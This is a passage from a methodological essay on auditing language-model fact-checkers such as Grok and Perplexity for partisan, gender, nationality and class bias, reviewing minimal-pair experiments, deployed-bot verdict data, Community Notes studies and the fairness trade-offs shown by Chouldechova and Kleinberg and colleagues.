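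Testing old claims on the live web is unreliable because the search may return evidence that nobody had when the claim first spread, including the fact-check that supplied the reference verdict. Ge and colleagues archived their search results so that others could repeat the test with the same pages. But they ran the searches in September 2024, when some of the claims were already years old. To recreate what a checker could have known when a claim first spread, an auditor has to save the pages then or exclude any that appeared or changed later.

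## Experiments that change only the speaker or the wording

Minimal pairs that change only the speaker avoid most of the problems with reference verdicts. The claim's truth stays the same, so if a model calls one version true and the other false, the auditor can tell that one verdict is wrong without knowing which.

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, built such minimal pairs from LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact claims. They gave six models 8,243 statements, each with the speaker's job title in neutral, male and female forms. GPT-4.1 Mini usually rated one statement, that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves, as false when it came from a "Judge" or a "Female Judge", but as true when it came from a "Male Judge".

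This works only if the claim means the same thing whoever makes it. Another of their examples is "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled", in which "I" refers to a different person each time the speaker changes. A third is attributed to a "Former Female President", although the United States has never had one. An auditor should leave out claims like these, because changing the speaker can change whether they are true.

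### Changes that happen by chance

Models often give different answers to the same prompt. If a model calls a claim false 90% of the time, two identical requests will get different verdicts in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Auditors therefore need to measure the noise floor, which is how much the answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues found that between 6.5% and 23.6% of verdicts changed when the speaker's gender did, depending on the model. They attribute these changes to gender alone. But they ran the models at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and didn't subtract the changes that would have occurred from repeating identical prompts. Much of the 23.6%, which comes from a model with only 3 billion parameters, could be noise.

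Random changes tend to cancel out, so it is safer to compare how often each group gets a "false" verdict overall. These differences were small. Three models rated statements attributed to men false slightly more often, with error rates for men and women differing by at most 2.81 points. Two models did so slightly more often for women, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference.

One result for GPT-4.1 Mini, however, doesn't look like noise. The neutral title got a different verdict from the other two on 7.42% of statements, compared with about 3% each for the male and female titles. If the differences were random, the three figures would be roughly equal. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model more consistent when a prompt mentioned gender. A simpler explanation is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" resemble each other more than either resembles "Judge".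 An audit of party labels that compares "Republican senator" only with "senator" has the same problem, because adding any label may affect the verdict.

### Party and nationality

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment in which human coders had read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The coders had to decide whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models of 70 billion parameters, once without a party and once with each of four party names. These were the effects on the models' labels:

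- The Greens' name made "positive" 13.9 points more likely.
- The name of the centre-left SPÖ made "positive" 6.7 points more likely.
- The name of the far-right FPÖ made "negative" 17.2 points more likely.

The centre-right ÖVP's name had a smaller negative effect, whereas the human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the FPÖ. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. On another 200 statements, mostly about less divisive subjects, party names made no systematic difference.

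These effects are large, but the models were judging what a statement meant, not whether it was true. Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that the party can be useful context for a sentence such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants". The experiment is therefore most relevant to the first step of fact-checking, when the checker works out what a vague claim means. If a model reads the same sentence more harshly when it is attributed to a right-wing party, it may check a different claim for each party.

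In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested the effect of an author's nationality. They had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, first with no author named and then with nine attributions, such as "a person from China" or another model. This produced 192,000 ratings in total.

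When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the author was given as "a person from China", and DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.18 points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22 and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51 points, which could have been chance.

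The models' explanations suggest that they were partly judging whether the stated author was likely to hold the view. DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold Beijing's view. Grok 2 gave 95% agreement to a statement in favour of universal healthcare, but 0% when it was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale argue that the models assume people agree with their governments, rather than being hostile to a nationality.

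A fact-checker could make the same mistake if it judged whether a claim is true partly by how likely the speaker was to make it. An accurate claim that Democrats usually make might then get a worse verdict when a Republican makes it. But Germani and Spitale measured agreement with opinions, so we can't infer much from the size of their effects about how often a true-or-false verdict would change.

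### Loaded words

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) left out the speaker and changed one term in the claim. They searched collections of German claims for politically charged words and their more neutral counterparts, then swapped one for the other. For example, they replaced "Sozialabgaben" (social contributions) with "Zwangsabgaben" (compulsory levies). Of 3,677 pairs, they kept the 930 that two annotators considered factually equivalent. Five annotators then judged whether each new word was more left-wing or right-wing than the old one, and whether it was judgemental.

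Six models (GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Mixtral 8x22B, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) rated each version of every claim true or false three times. One prompt only asked for a verdict, and another also told the model to be objective. Maverick gave too few valid answers to the second prompt to analyse. Jakob and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of the new word affected the odds of a "true" verdict, controlling for the model's verdict on the original claim.

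A judgemental word made every model more likely to answer "false". It multiplied the odds of "true" by 0.13 to 0.54, depending on the model and prompt. A 50% chance of being called true would fall to between 11% and 35%.

Political direction had a significant effect in only 6 of 33 tests, compared with 32 of 33 for judgemental words. Some of those six effects favoured the left and others the right. Telling models to be objective didn't reliably help. Given that instruction, Llama 3.3 70B went from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic claims.

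Loaded wording mattered more than political direction, but comparing the coefficients directly exaggerates the gap. The regression codes a move to the left as −1 and a move to the right as +1, so the difference between a left-wing and a right-wing word is twice the political coefficient. For Maverick, this difference is 0.56, nearly as large as the 0.61 for a judgemental word.

The political labels are also unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha for the direction of the shift was only 0.22, and most annotators were on the economic left. Mistaken labels usually make a real effect harder to detect, so these results are only weak evidence that political direction doesn't matter. Jakob and colleagues say their results don't show that models lack political bias.

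Changing a word is a less clean test than changing the speaker, because a different word may change the claim. Someone who writes "climate hysteria" instead of "climate crisis" asserts that the alarm is exaggerated, and a checker could reasonably reject that. An auditor who finds that a party's posts get more "false" verdicts should therefore check whether the party uses more loaded language. If it does, the remedy may be to restate each claim neutrally before judging it.

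### The poster's job

The most careful experiment of this kind varies the poster's social class. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, Nouar AlDahoul and Yasir Zaki (October 2026) showed models PolitiFact claims as social media posts, with an invented profile of the poster. One post said "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar", which PolitiFact had rated false. The profile described the poster as a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a vice president at a logistics company, and nothing else changed.

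They first wanted to know whether post-training, which turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant, makes models doubt people with lower-status jobs. They compared six open models before and after this stage on 1,792 claims. For each prompt they read the probabilities of the two possible answers and calculated:

p = probability of "False" / (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

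The job gap is the difference in p between lower-status and higher-status posters. AlDahoul and Zaki express it in probit units, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when p is near 50%.

The gap grew reliably in only two models, by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, which is less than one percentage point. Both had gone through Tülu-3, an openly published training recipe. Recipes from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had no such effect, and Google's model failed one of the checks. The most informative comparison is with Meta's version of Llama 3.1 70B, which starts from the same base model as Tülu-3 70B and whose gap changed by −0.002.

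In OLMo-2, the effect nearly disappeared (+0.001) when the job appeared on a profile card instead of in a natural-sounding bio. An audit that presents the speaker in only one way could easily miss an effect or overstate how general it is.

AlDahoul and Zaki also examined OLMo-2's internal states. A simple classifier could identify the poster's job from these states almost perfectly both before and after post-training, so post-training did not introduce this information. They then took the average difference between the internal states for lower-status and higher-status posters, and added it to the model's state just before it answered. This shifted the base model's answers towards "true" and the post-trained model's answers towards "false". The reversal appeared at supervised fine-tuning, when the model is trained on example conversations. They searched 866,138 of those conversations but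 found no single source that explained the reversal.

Changing the poster's status changed the verdict in only about 2% of pairs at every stage of training. These differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 points in the base model and were balanced in the final model. If we look only at the label a user would see, post-training removed a slight leniency and didn't create a bias.

### Seven commercial models

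On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki put 800 of the claims to seven commercial models. Most don't reveal their probabilities, so they rated from 0 to 100 how likely each claim was to be false. In this table, a positive number would mean more doubt of lower-status posters:

| Model | Difference in rating (points) | 95% interval | Difference in "false" verdicts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
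| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 | −1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 | −0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.024 (probit) | −0.042 to −0.007 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 | 0.00 |

None of the seven models rated claims from lower-status posters as less credible. After a correction for testing seven models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably rated them as more credible. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small bias against lower-status posters in these ratings.

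The balanced accuracy range mentioned earlier, 0.62 to 0.79, comes from the same test. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.62 and 0.63, because they labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Given those scores, they must have labelled more than 90% of the false claims correctly.

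The models earned these scores under demanding conditions. The prompts contained the post but no evidence, and asked for only "True" or "False". AlDahoul and Zaki turned reasoning off for the Claude and newer GPT models and set it to low for Gemini. The models would probably fact-check better with search and more time to reason.

### Checks that caught false findings

The job effect is so small that almost any flaw in the experiment could produce a similar result. AlDahoul and Zaki helpfully describe three false or uninterpretable results from earlier stages of their project.

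The first came from irrelevant details. Some profiles included a star sign, or an emoji for the poster's favourite colour, neither of which can bear on whether a claim is true. Post-training changed one model's reaction to the emoji by as much as 0.029, more than the job effect. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore measured how much reactions to such details usually drift, and accepted a job effect only if

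change in job gap − 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift²) > 0

A party audit can do the same by swapping star signs as well as parties.

The second false finding came from an adjustment that looked reasonable. Post-training makes models better at separating true claims from false ones, which could magnify an existing gap, so AlDahoul and Zaki at first scaled up the base model's gap before subtracting it from the post-trained model's gap. Suppose the gap is −0.04 before post-training and −0.03 after, and the model has become 2.5 times better at separating claims. The raw change is +0.01, but the adjusted change is −0.03 − 2.5 × (−0.04) = +0.07. The adjustment made a 7-billion-parameter model seem to show an effect of +0.069, although the raw change was +0.011 on the original claims and −0.007 on new ones.

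The third problem was that some models couldn't do the task at all but still produced plausible-looking effects. AlDahoul and Zaki required each model to put at least half its probability on the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and to separate true claims from false ones reasonably well. Each model also had to pass a positive control, a test in which the auditor expects a reaction. Some posters were shown with a record of two earlier posts rated false, and the model had to give their claims a lower probability of being true. Five of the 11 open models failed at least one check. One put no more than 3% of its probability on the permitted answers after training.

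Without a positive control, finding no bias may mean only that the model ignored the profile. All seven commercial models passed the control when they gave ratings or probabilities. With one-word verdicts, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed it, because their verdicts barely changed with the poster's record. The small differences in the table's last column are therefore weak evidence that those three are unbiased.

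AlDahoul and Zaki also fixed their rules before each run. When they first looked inside OLMo-2, the planned test narrowly failed, but they noticed the reversal described above, wrote it down as a prediction and confirmed it on 400 new claims. They didn't register their plans publicly, so readers have to take their word for the order of events. They do disclose that they added GPT-5.4 mini after analysing the other six commercial models, which made the correction stricter, so GPT-4o's result, which had been just significant, narrowly missed significance.

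Their results on party are much more tentative. They attributed 552 politically neutral claims to posters labelled "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Post-training shifted Llama 3.1 70B by 0.021 and Tülu-3 70B by 0.064 towards doubting the Republican more, but shifted OLMo-2 by 0.024 in the opposite direction. The direction seems to depend on the base model, whereas the job effect depended on the post-training recipe. The shift in Tülu-3 was three times its job effect, so party deserves a separate study. The commercial test didn't include party labels, so its reassuring result doesn't extend to partisan bias.

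### What changing the speaker can't detect

A model can treat every speaker alike and still favour one side's claims. If it wrongly rejects a claim that conservatives often make, whether the speaker is a Republican or a Democrat, the identity effect will be zero.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) suggests one way this could arise. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets of facts, from which they had removed the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. *Large Means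 Left* (2025) also reports more left-leaning bias in larger language models.

The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weaker or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues tested whether the true and false statements differed in style in ways that happened to match political language, but this explained the results for only one collection, and they left the cause open.

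This is a reason for caution about training, but it doesn't measure wrong verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, and many such statements are about what governments should do. The largest model trained this way had 6.9 billion parameters.

Minimal pairs can also miss bias in the sources, because a checker that relies on skewed sources will use them for both versions of a claim. *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) asked three older chatbots to support or rebut political claims using ten news outlets, a roughly balanced mix of left, right and centre. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN far more often than Fox News or the *New York Post*. Most of the headlines they gave didn't match any real article, so this shows which outlets the models tended to name, not what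 a search would return.

The speaker's name can also change what the checker searches for. An auditor who supplies the same documents for both versions will miss this, so at least some tests should let the system run its own search each time.

Either problem could contribute to the higher rate of "inaccurate" verdicts that Renault and colleagues found for Republican-leaning accounts, even if neither bot reacted to party labels.

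### Whether a speaker's record is evidence

For their positive control, AlDahoul and Zaki assume that a model should doubt someone who has posted falsehoods before. This is reasonable within limits. If such people are twice as likely as others to be wrong, and the other evidence gives a claim a 50% chance of being false, the speaker's record raises that chance to 67%.

A speaker's record matters much less once there is good evidence about the claim itself. If documents have already reduced the chance that the claim is false to 1%, the same record raises that chance only to about 2%. So the record mostly changes verdicts when the evidence is weak, and in those cases a fact-checker should often answer "not enough information" anyway. Using the record can also compound errors, because one mistaken "false" verdict makes another about the same speaker more likely.

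A speaker's party is harder to justify as evidence, since using it means judging people by what others in their party have said. A checker that used each party's past rate of false claims might be right more often overall, but it would also call more true claims false for the party with the higher rate. Vallejo Vera and Driggers say such cues can help when a model's assumptions are correct, but researchers can rarely find out what those assumptions are.

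For a public verdict on a checkable claim, it seems best to hide the speaker unless the claim can't be understood without one. A platform could still use a poster's record to decide which posts to check first. If the platform hides speakers in this way, a good checker will fail AlDahoul and Zaki's positive control, and the auditor will need another way to confirm that the model has read the profile. The auditor could use a claim such as "I have never held public office", whose truth depends on who is speaking.

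## Verdicts given by deployed systems, compared by party

In experiments that swap a speaker's label, auditors write the prompts. On X, users pick the posts and ask the questions, and the bots answer in public, so auditors can sort thousands of real verdicts by the poster's party. These records can reveal differences between parties in how often the bots give each verdict, but the cause is much harder to find.

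### Requests to Grok and Perplexity

Renault and colleagues have revised their count of the fact-checking requests that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported a total of almost 1.4 million from an early version of the paper. The February 2026 version has the 1.67 million mentioned earlier. The latest version, from September 2026, has 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren.

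People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. In the February version, users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, which the larger number of requests wouldn't by itself explain. Users' choice of posts would explain it if they asked about only the most doubtful Republican posts but a more ordinary mix of Democratic ones.

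The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts they had both rated. On 13.6% of posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so a user who dislikes one bot's answer has about a one in seven chance of getting the opposite answer from the other. At least one bot must have given an in-between rating on the remaining third, so most of the disagreement was about whether a claim was clear enough to rate true or false.

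The comparison with professional fact-checkers changed more between versions than the number of requests did. In the February version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. In the September version, which used 188 posts instead of 100, Grok was only 1.4 points below the fact-checkers. With so few posts, each of these figures could easily be off by several points. The newer data provide little evidence that Grok agrees with fact-checkers less than they agree with one another.

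The fact-checkers' agreement with each other is a weak standard for judging a bot, though. They could rate a post false, uncertain or true. If they used the three labels equally often, they would agree a third of the time by chance, and their 59.3% agreement in the September version would give a kappa of only 0.39. Overall agreement also can't show whether a bot is fair to both parties, because a bot could match the fact-checkers on 58% of all posts while rejecting accurate posts from one party far more often than accurate posts from the other.

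The February version also compared the public Grok bot with the models xAI offers developers through a paid API, an interface that lets a program send prompts. The API models agreed with the fact-checkers more than the public bot did, and about as much as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. An auditor who tests the API and reports the result as "Grok" may therefore overestimate how closely the bot on X agrees with fact-checkers.

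This difference may have several causes. The public bot usually replies within about a minute, often in the middle of an argument, and xAI may give it different instructions. The API models may also have had more online evidence to draw on if the researchers queried them later. An auditor could test this by sending each post to the API as soon as a user asks the public bot about it. Until someone does, a party gap measured through the API may not match what users see.

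The December 2025 version of *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. If the notes were right, the bots missed these falsehoods. An auditor would have to calculate the figure separately for Republicans and Democrats to find out whether the misses favour a party.

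### How Grok answers

Wack and Warren studied a later period, January and February 2026. They took a 10% random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. They dropped deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, leaving 29,294 posts. A Claude model sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

Of the posts that Grok answered, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. The 51.4% mentioned earlier is the share judged true after leaving out the mixed and declined answers. It falls to 46.9% if each request counts separately, because posts that Grok judged false attracted more requests. The choice between counting posts and counting requests would also affect a comparison by party. If one party's false posts spread more widely, counting requests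 will show a larger gap than counting posts.

Wack and Warren also had Perplexity judge the central claims of 600 of the posts. Where it could resolve the claim, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right each time, one in five of those "false" verdicts was about an accurate post. Of 167 claims on which Grok had given a mixed verdict, Perplexity judged 100 accurate. An audit that compares parties should therefore count mixed verdicts too, since a bot could treat a party unfairly by giving mixed verdicts on its accurate posts.

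Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. The lack of named sources makes it hard for readers to check verdicts and for auditors to find out whether Grok relies on different sources for each party's posts. The answers that name a source may not be typical of the rest.

### What a gap in verdict rates can prove

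Suppose 40% of group A's posts and 25% of group B's are false. A checker flags as false 85% of the false posts and 10% of the true posts in each group. It will flag 40% of A's posts and 29% of B's, even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

Members of both parties can complain about the checker. It flags members of A more often, but its flags on B's posts are right only 74% of the time, compared with 85% for A. Because B has fewer false posts, a larger share of the flags on its posts are mistakes.

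Now suppose that both groups' posts are false 25% of the time, but the checker wrongly flags 25% of A's true posts and only 10% of B's. It again flags 40% of A's posts and 29% of B's. This table shows both versions of group A beside group B, which is the same in each case:

| Per 2,000 posts | Group B | Group A, if it posts more falsehoods | Group A, if the checker treats it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
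| False posts | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| False posts flagged | 425 (85%) | 680 (85%) | 425 (85%) |
| True posts flagged | 150 (10%) | 120 (10%) | 375 (25%) |
| All posts flagged | 575 (29%) | 800 (40%) | 800 (40%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 85% | 53% |

An auditor who knows only that a checker flagged 40% of group A's posts and 29% of group B's can't tell why the rates differ. So the higher rate of "inaccurate" verdicts on Republican posts doesn't show that the bots are biased or that Republicans post more falsehoods.

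The size of a gap can sometimes rule out equal treatment. If a checker catches the same share s of false posts in both groups and wrongly flags the same share f of true ones, then:

verdict-rate gap = (s − f) × difference in the share of posts that are false

In the example, this is (0.85 − 0.10) × 15 points = 11.25 points. Since s − f can't exceed 1, a checker with equal error rates will never produce a gap larger than the real difference between the groups. Auditors would need to know that difference before they could use this limit to test a checker. If they had good evidence that the parties differed by 5 points, an 11-point gap would prove that the checker's error rates were unequal.

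### Why the fairness measures can't all be equal

Two proofs show that a checker generally cannot be fair in every sense at once, with the same error rates for both groups and flags that are equally reliable. The proofs followed a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that among people who didn't go on to reoffend, the program rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

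Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both sides could be right. Applied to fact-checking, let r be the share of a group's posts that are false, and v the share of flags that are right. Then:

f = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

If two groups have different values of r, they can't have the same f, v and s unless the checker flags no accurate posts or catches no false ones. If a platform wants 85% of the flags on each group to be right and 85% of each group's false posts to be caught, f is (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.15 / 0.85) × 0.85 = 10% for group A and (0.25 / 0.75) × (0.15 / 0.85) × 0.85 = 5% for group B. An accurate post by a member of A would be twice as likely to be flagged as one by a member of B, and the verdict-rate gap would grow from 11 points to 15.

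Making the verdict rates equal is worse. To flag 40% of B's posts without catching more of its false ones, the checker would have to wrongly flag 25% of B's true posts. If it instead cut the share of A's posts it flags to 29% by missing more false ones, it would catch only 57% of A's false posts. A platform that promised to flag both parties equally often would have to make extra mistakes about one of them whenever their shares of false posts differed.

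Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a checker gives each post a probability of being false. Let x be the average probability it gives to true posts and y the average it gives to false ones. If the checker is calibrated within a group, its average probability across all the group's posts must equal r, the share that are false:

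(1 − r)x + ry = r

Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = r / (1 − r), so the share of false posts, r, determines the ratio of x to 1 − y. If r differs between the groups, x and y can't both be equal across groups unless the checker is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. For example, if true posts get an average probability of 20% in both groups, false posts must average 70% in group A and 40% in group B.

Different base rates don't excuse unequal error rates, because a checker can still catch the same share of false posts and wrongly flag the same share of true ones in both parties. For public labels, equal error rates seem a better aim than equally reliable flags, because they keep an accurate poster's risk of a wrongful flag from depending on what others in the party post. The platform would have to accept that flags on one party's posts are less reliable, and it could tell readers by how much.

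### Evidence that the parties share different amounts of misinformation

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Twitter later suspended substantially more of the conservative users, who had supported Donald Trump. But these users had shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so even a neutral rule against misinformation would have led to more suspensions among them.

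Professional fact-checkers had decided which sites were low-quality, so their politics could have affected the result. Mosleh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties, and from Republicans alone. Conservatives still shared more links to low-quality sites, which is strong evidence that fact-checkers' politics don't explain the whole difference.

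Politicians' posts show a similar difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports the share of links in these posts that led to untrustworthy sites, using a list compiled independently of NewsGuard. Among Republicans, the share rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022. Among Democrats, it was below 1% in both periods.

A site's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a post is true, since an unreliable site can publish accurate stories and most posts contain no link. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) avoided this problem by using Community Notes, where users judge the post itself. They examined 218,382 English-language notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024, in which users called a post misleading. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts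 the poster followed, and used a language model to settle unclear cases.

About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. X's algorithm rated 10.41% of the notes on Republicans' posts "helpful", compared with 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. Among the 19,569 helpful notes, those on Republicans' posts outnumbered those on Democrats' posts by 2.3 to 1. The imbalance was greatest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, at 64%.

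Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, so having more Republicans on the platform can't explain why Republicans are flagged more often. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both justified dropping professional fact-checkers by saying that the fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. Renault and colleagues answer that a system that relies on users from both sides also flags Republicans far more often.

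The higher rate of helpful notes on Republicans' posts suggests that note writers weren't strongly biased against Republicans, but it doesn't rule out a moderate bias. If the notes had been written on flimsy grounds, raters would probably have rejected more of them, and they rejected fewer. But a checker can be biased against a group and still be right more often when it flags that group's posts. In the earlier example, suppose that group A does post more falsehoods, and that the checker wrongly flags 15% of A's true posts and 10% of B's. Its flags would still be right 79% of the time for A's posts, compared with 74% for B's.

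The 2.3-to-1 ratio also isn't a ratio of falsehood rates. Note writers concentrate on posts with large audiences, and a random sample of posts doesn't show which party has more of these widely seen posts. Some helpful notes object to something other than a falsehood. Wack and Warren looked at 171 notes that X had displayed under posts Grok judged true, and 37% of the notes objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail without disputing the central claim.

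Studies with quite different judges and measures found partisan differences in the same direction, including one in which all the judges were Republicans. Some of the gap between parties in the bots' verdict rates therefore very likely comes from a real difference in what people post. These studies didn't measure the bots' mistakes by party, so they don't establish how much of the gap that difference explains.

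### Evidence that selection and shared sources create the gap

Conservative critics of fact-checking have counted PolitiFact's rulings on politicians and found large differences between the parties. NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) reports that from June to October 2025, PolitiFact rated Republicans "mostly false" or worse in 52 of 62 checks (84%) and Democrats in 4 of 21 (19%). From January to October, the figures were 110 of 130 for Republicans and 13 of 45 for Democrats. Trump received 50 of those 110 Republican ratings, from 54 checks. Without him, the Republican figure was 60 of 76 (79%).

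These gaps in verdict rates can't show that PolitiFact got any ruling wrong, but they do raise a serious question about how its editors choose claims. Two equally honest parties could each make 1,000 checkable statements, 250 of them false. If an outlet checked 50 false and 10 true statements from one party, and 5 false and 20 true ones from the other, and ruled correctly on all of them, it would rate 83% of the first party's checked statements false and 20% of the second's.

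PolitiFact's ratings of Democrats also changed quickly. Graham (2026), in *Alert The Media! PolitiFact Located a Lying Dem*, found that PolitiFact rated no Democratic official "mostly false" or worse in the first quarter of 2026, but did so in 8 of 16 checks in May and June. Graham, a conservative media critic, takes this as a sign that PolitiFact was correcting course. Part of the swing probably came from which claims the editors chose, since it seems unlikely that Democrats' honesty changed that much within months. However, sixteen checks is a very small sample, and politicians may make wilder claims as an election approaches. For the first half of the year, Graham's figures for "mostly false" or worse were 71% for Republicans and 31% for Democrats.

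Some complaints are about contested claims. NewsBusters objects that PolitiFact rated Trump "false" for calling the New York politician Zohran Mamdani a communist, but lets Democrats call Trump a fascist unchallenged. Whether either label fits depends partly on its definition. An outlet that rules on one party's labels and ignores the other's will widen the gap between the parties' ratings without misstating a fact.

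As its defenders can point out, PolitiFact had a good reason to check more Republican statements in 2025, because Republicans controlled the White House and Congress and journalists should scrutinise the people in power. But that doesn't explain why a larger share of the Republican statements it checked were false. The explanation must be either a real difference between the parties or a difference in how the editors choose statements from each.

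Some evidence suggests that the ratings carry real information. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, by Mosleh and Rand, used PolitiFact's rulings to score how often public figures made false statements. People who followed figures with worse scores also shared news from lower-quality outlets, as judged by both fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the followers' ideology, which would be unlikely if the rulings reflected only partisan bias. But the result mostly compares people with similar politics, so it can't show that the gap between the parties is the right size.

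Users, rather than editors, choose the claims that bots check. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) notes that both professional and community fact-checkers target right-leaning misinformation more often, and that fact-checking on X concentrates on posts and users with high engagement. If users who ask Grok about Republicans mostly pick viral posts that already look suspicious, while those who ask about Democrats pick routine political statements, Grok's verdicts will differ by party even if it is perfectly fair.

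Shared sources could also produce a partisan gap. Grok and Perplexity may not be independent of each other, even though rival companies make them and Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has accused fact-checkers of bias against Republicans. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Grok continues to rely on mainstream sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. If both bots draw on much the same websites, they can share a slant and still disagree on many individual posts, because each also makes its own random mistakes.

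Professional fact-checkers read many of those sources too, which makes this kind of bias very hard to detect. In the earlier version of group A, the checker wrongly flags 375 of 1,500 true posts. Suppose the fact-checkers who supply the reference verdicts make the same mistake on 225 of those 375 posts and are right about everything else. An auditor would then count 725 of A's 2,000 posts as false and 1,275 as true. The checker would seem to catch 90% of A's false posts and wrongly flag only 12% of its true ones, close to the 10% for group B. The auditor would wrongly conclude that A posts more falsehoods and that the checker is nearly fair.

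No one has shown that errors this large and this one-sided exist, and the ratings by Republicans in the study by Mosleh and colleagues are evidence against them. But those Republicans rated news sites, while the bots judge single claims. Even if everyone agreed about which sites were trustworthy, a bot and a fact-checker could both rely on the same flawed report when judging a claim about immigration or crime figures.

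### Data that could separate the explanations

To separate a real difference from selection, auditors need posts that neither editors nor users have chosen. They could draw posts at random from Republican and Democratic accounts with audiences of similar size, keep those that make a checkable claim, and estimate what share are false for each party. They could then do the same with posts that users had asked the bots about. If the parties differ among the posts users asked about but hardly differ among the random ones, selection explains most of the gap.

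To test for a shared slant, the auditors need judges who don't all rely on the same outlets. They could use the kind of panel described earlier, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, evidence that includes sources each side trusts, and the poster's name hidden. If the Republican judges alone find as large a difference between the parties as the Democratic judges do, liberal bias in the reference verdicts can't explain it. If the Republican judges find no difference, the result depends on who judges, and the auditors will need to look at the disputed posts one by one.

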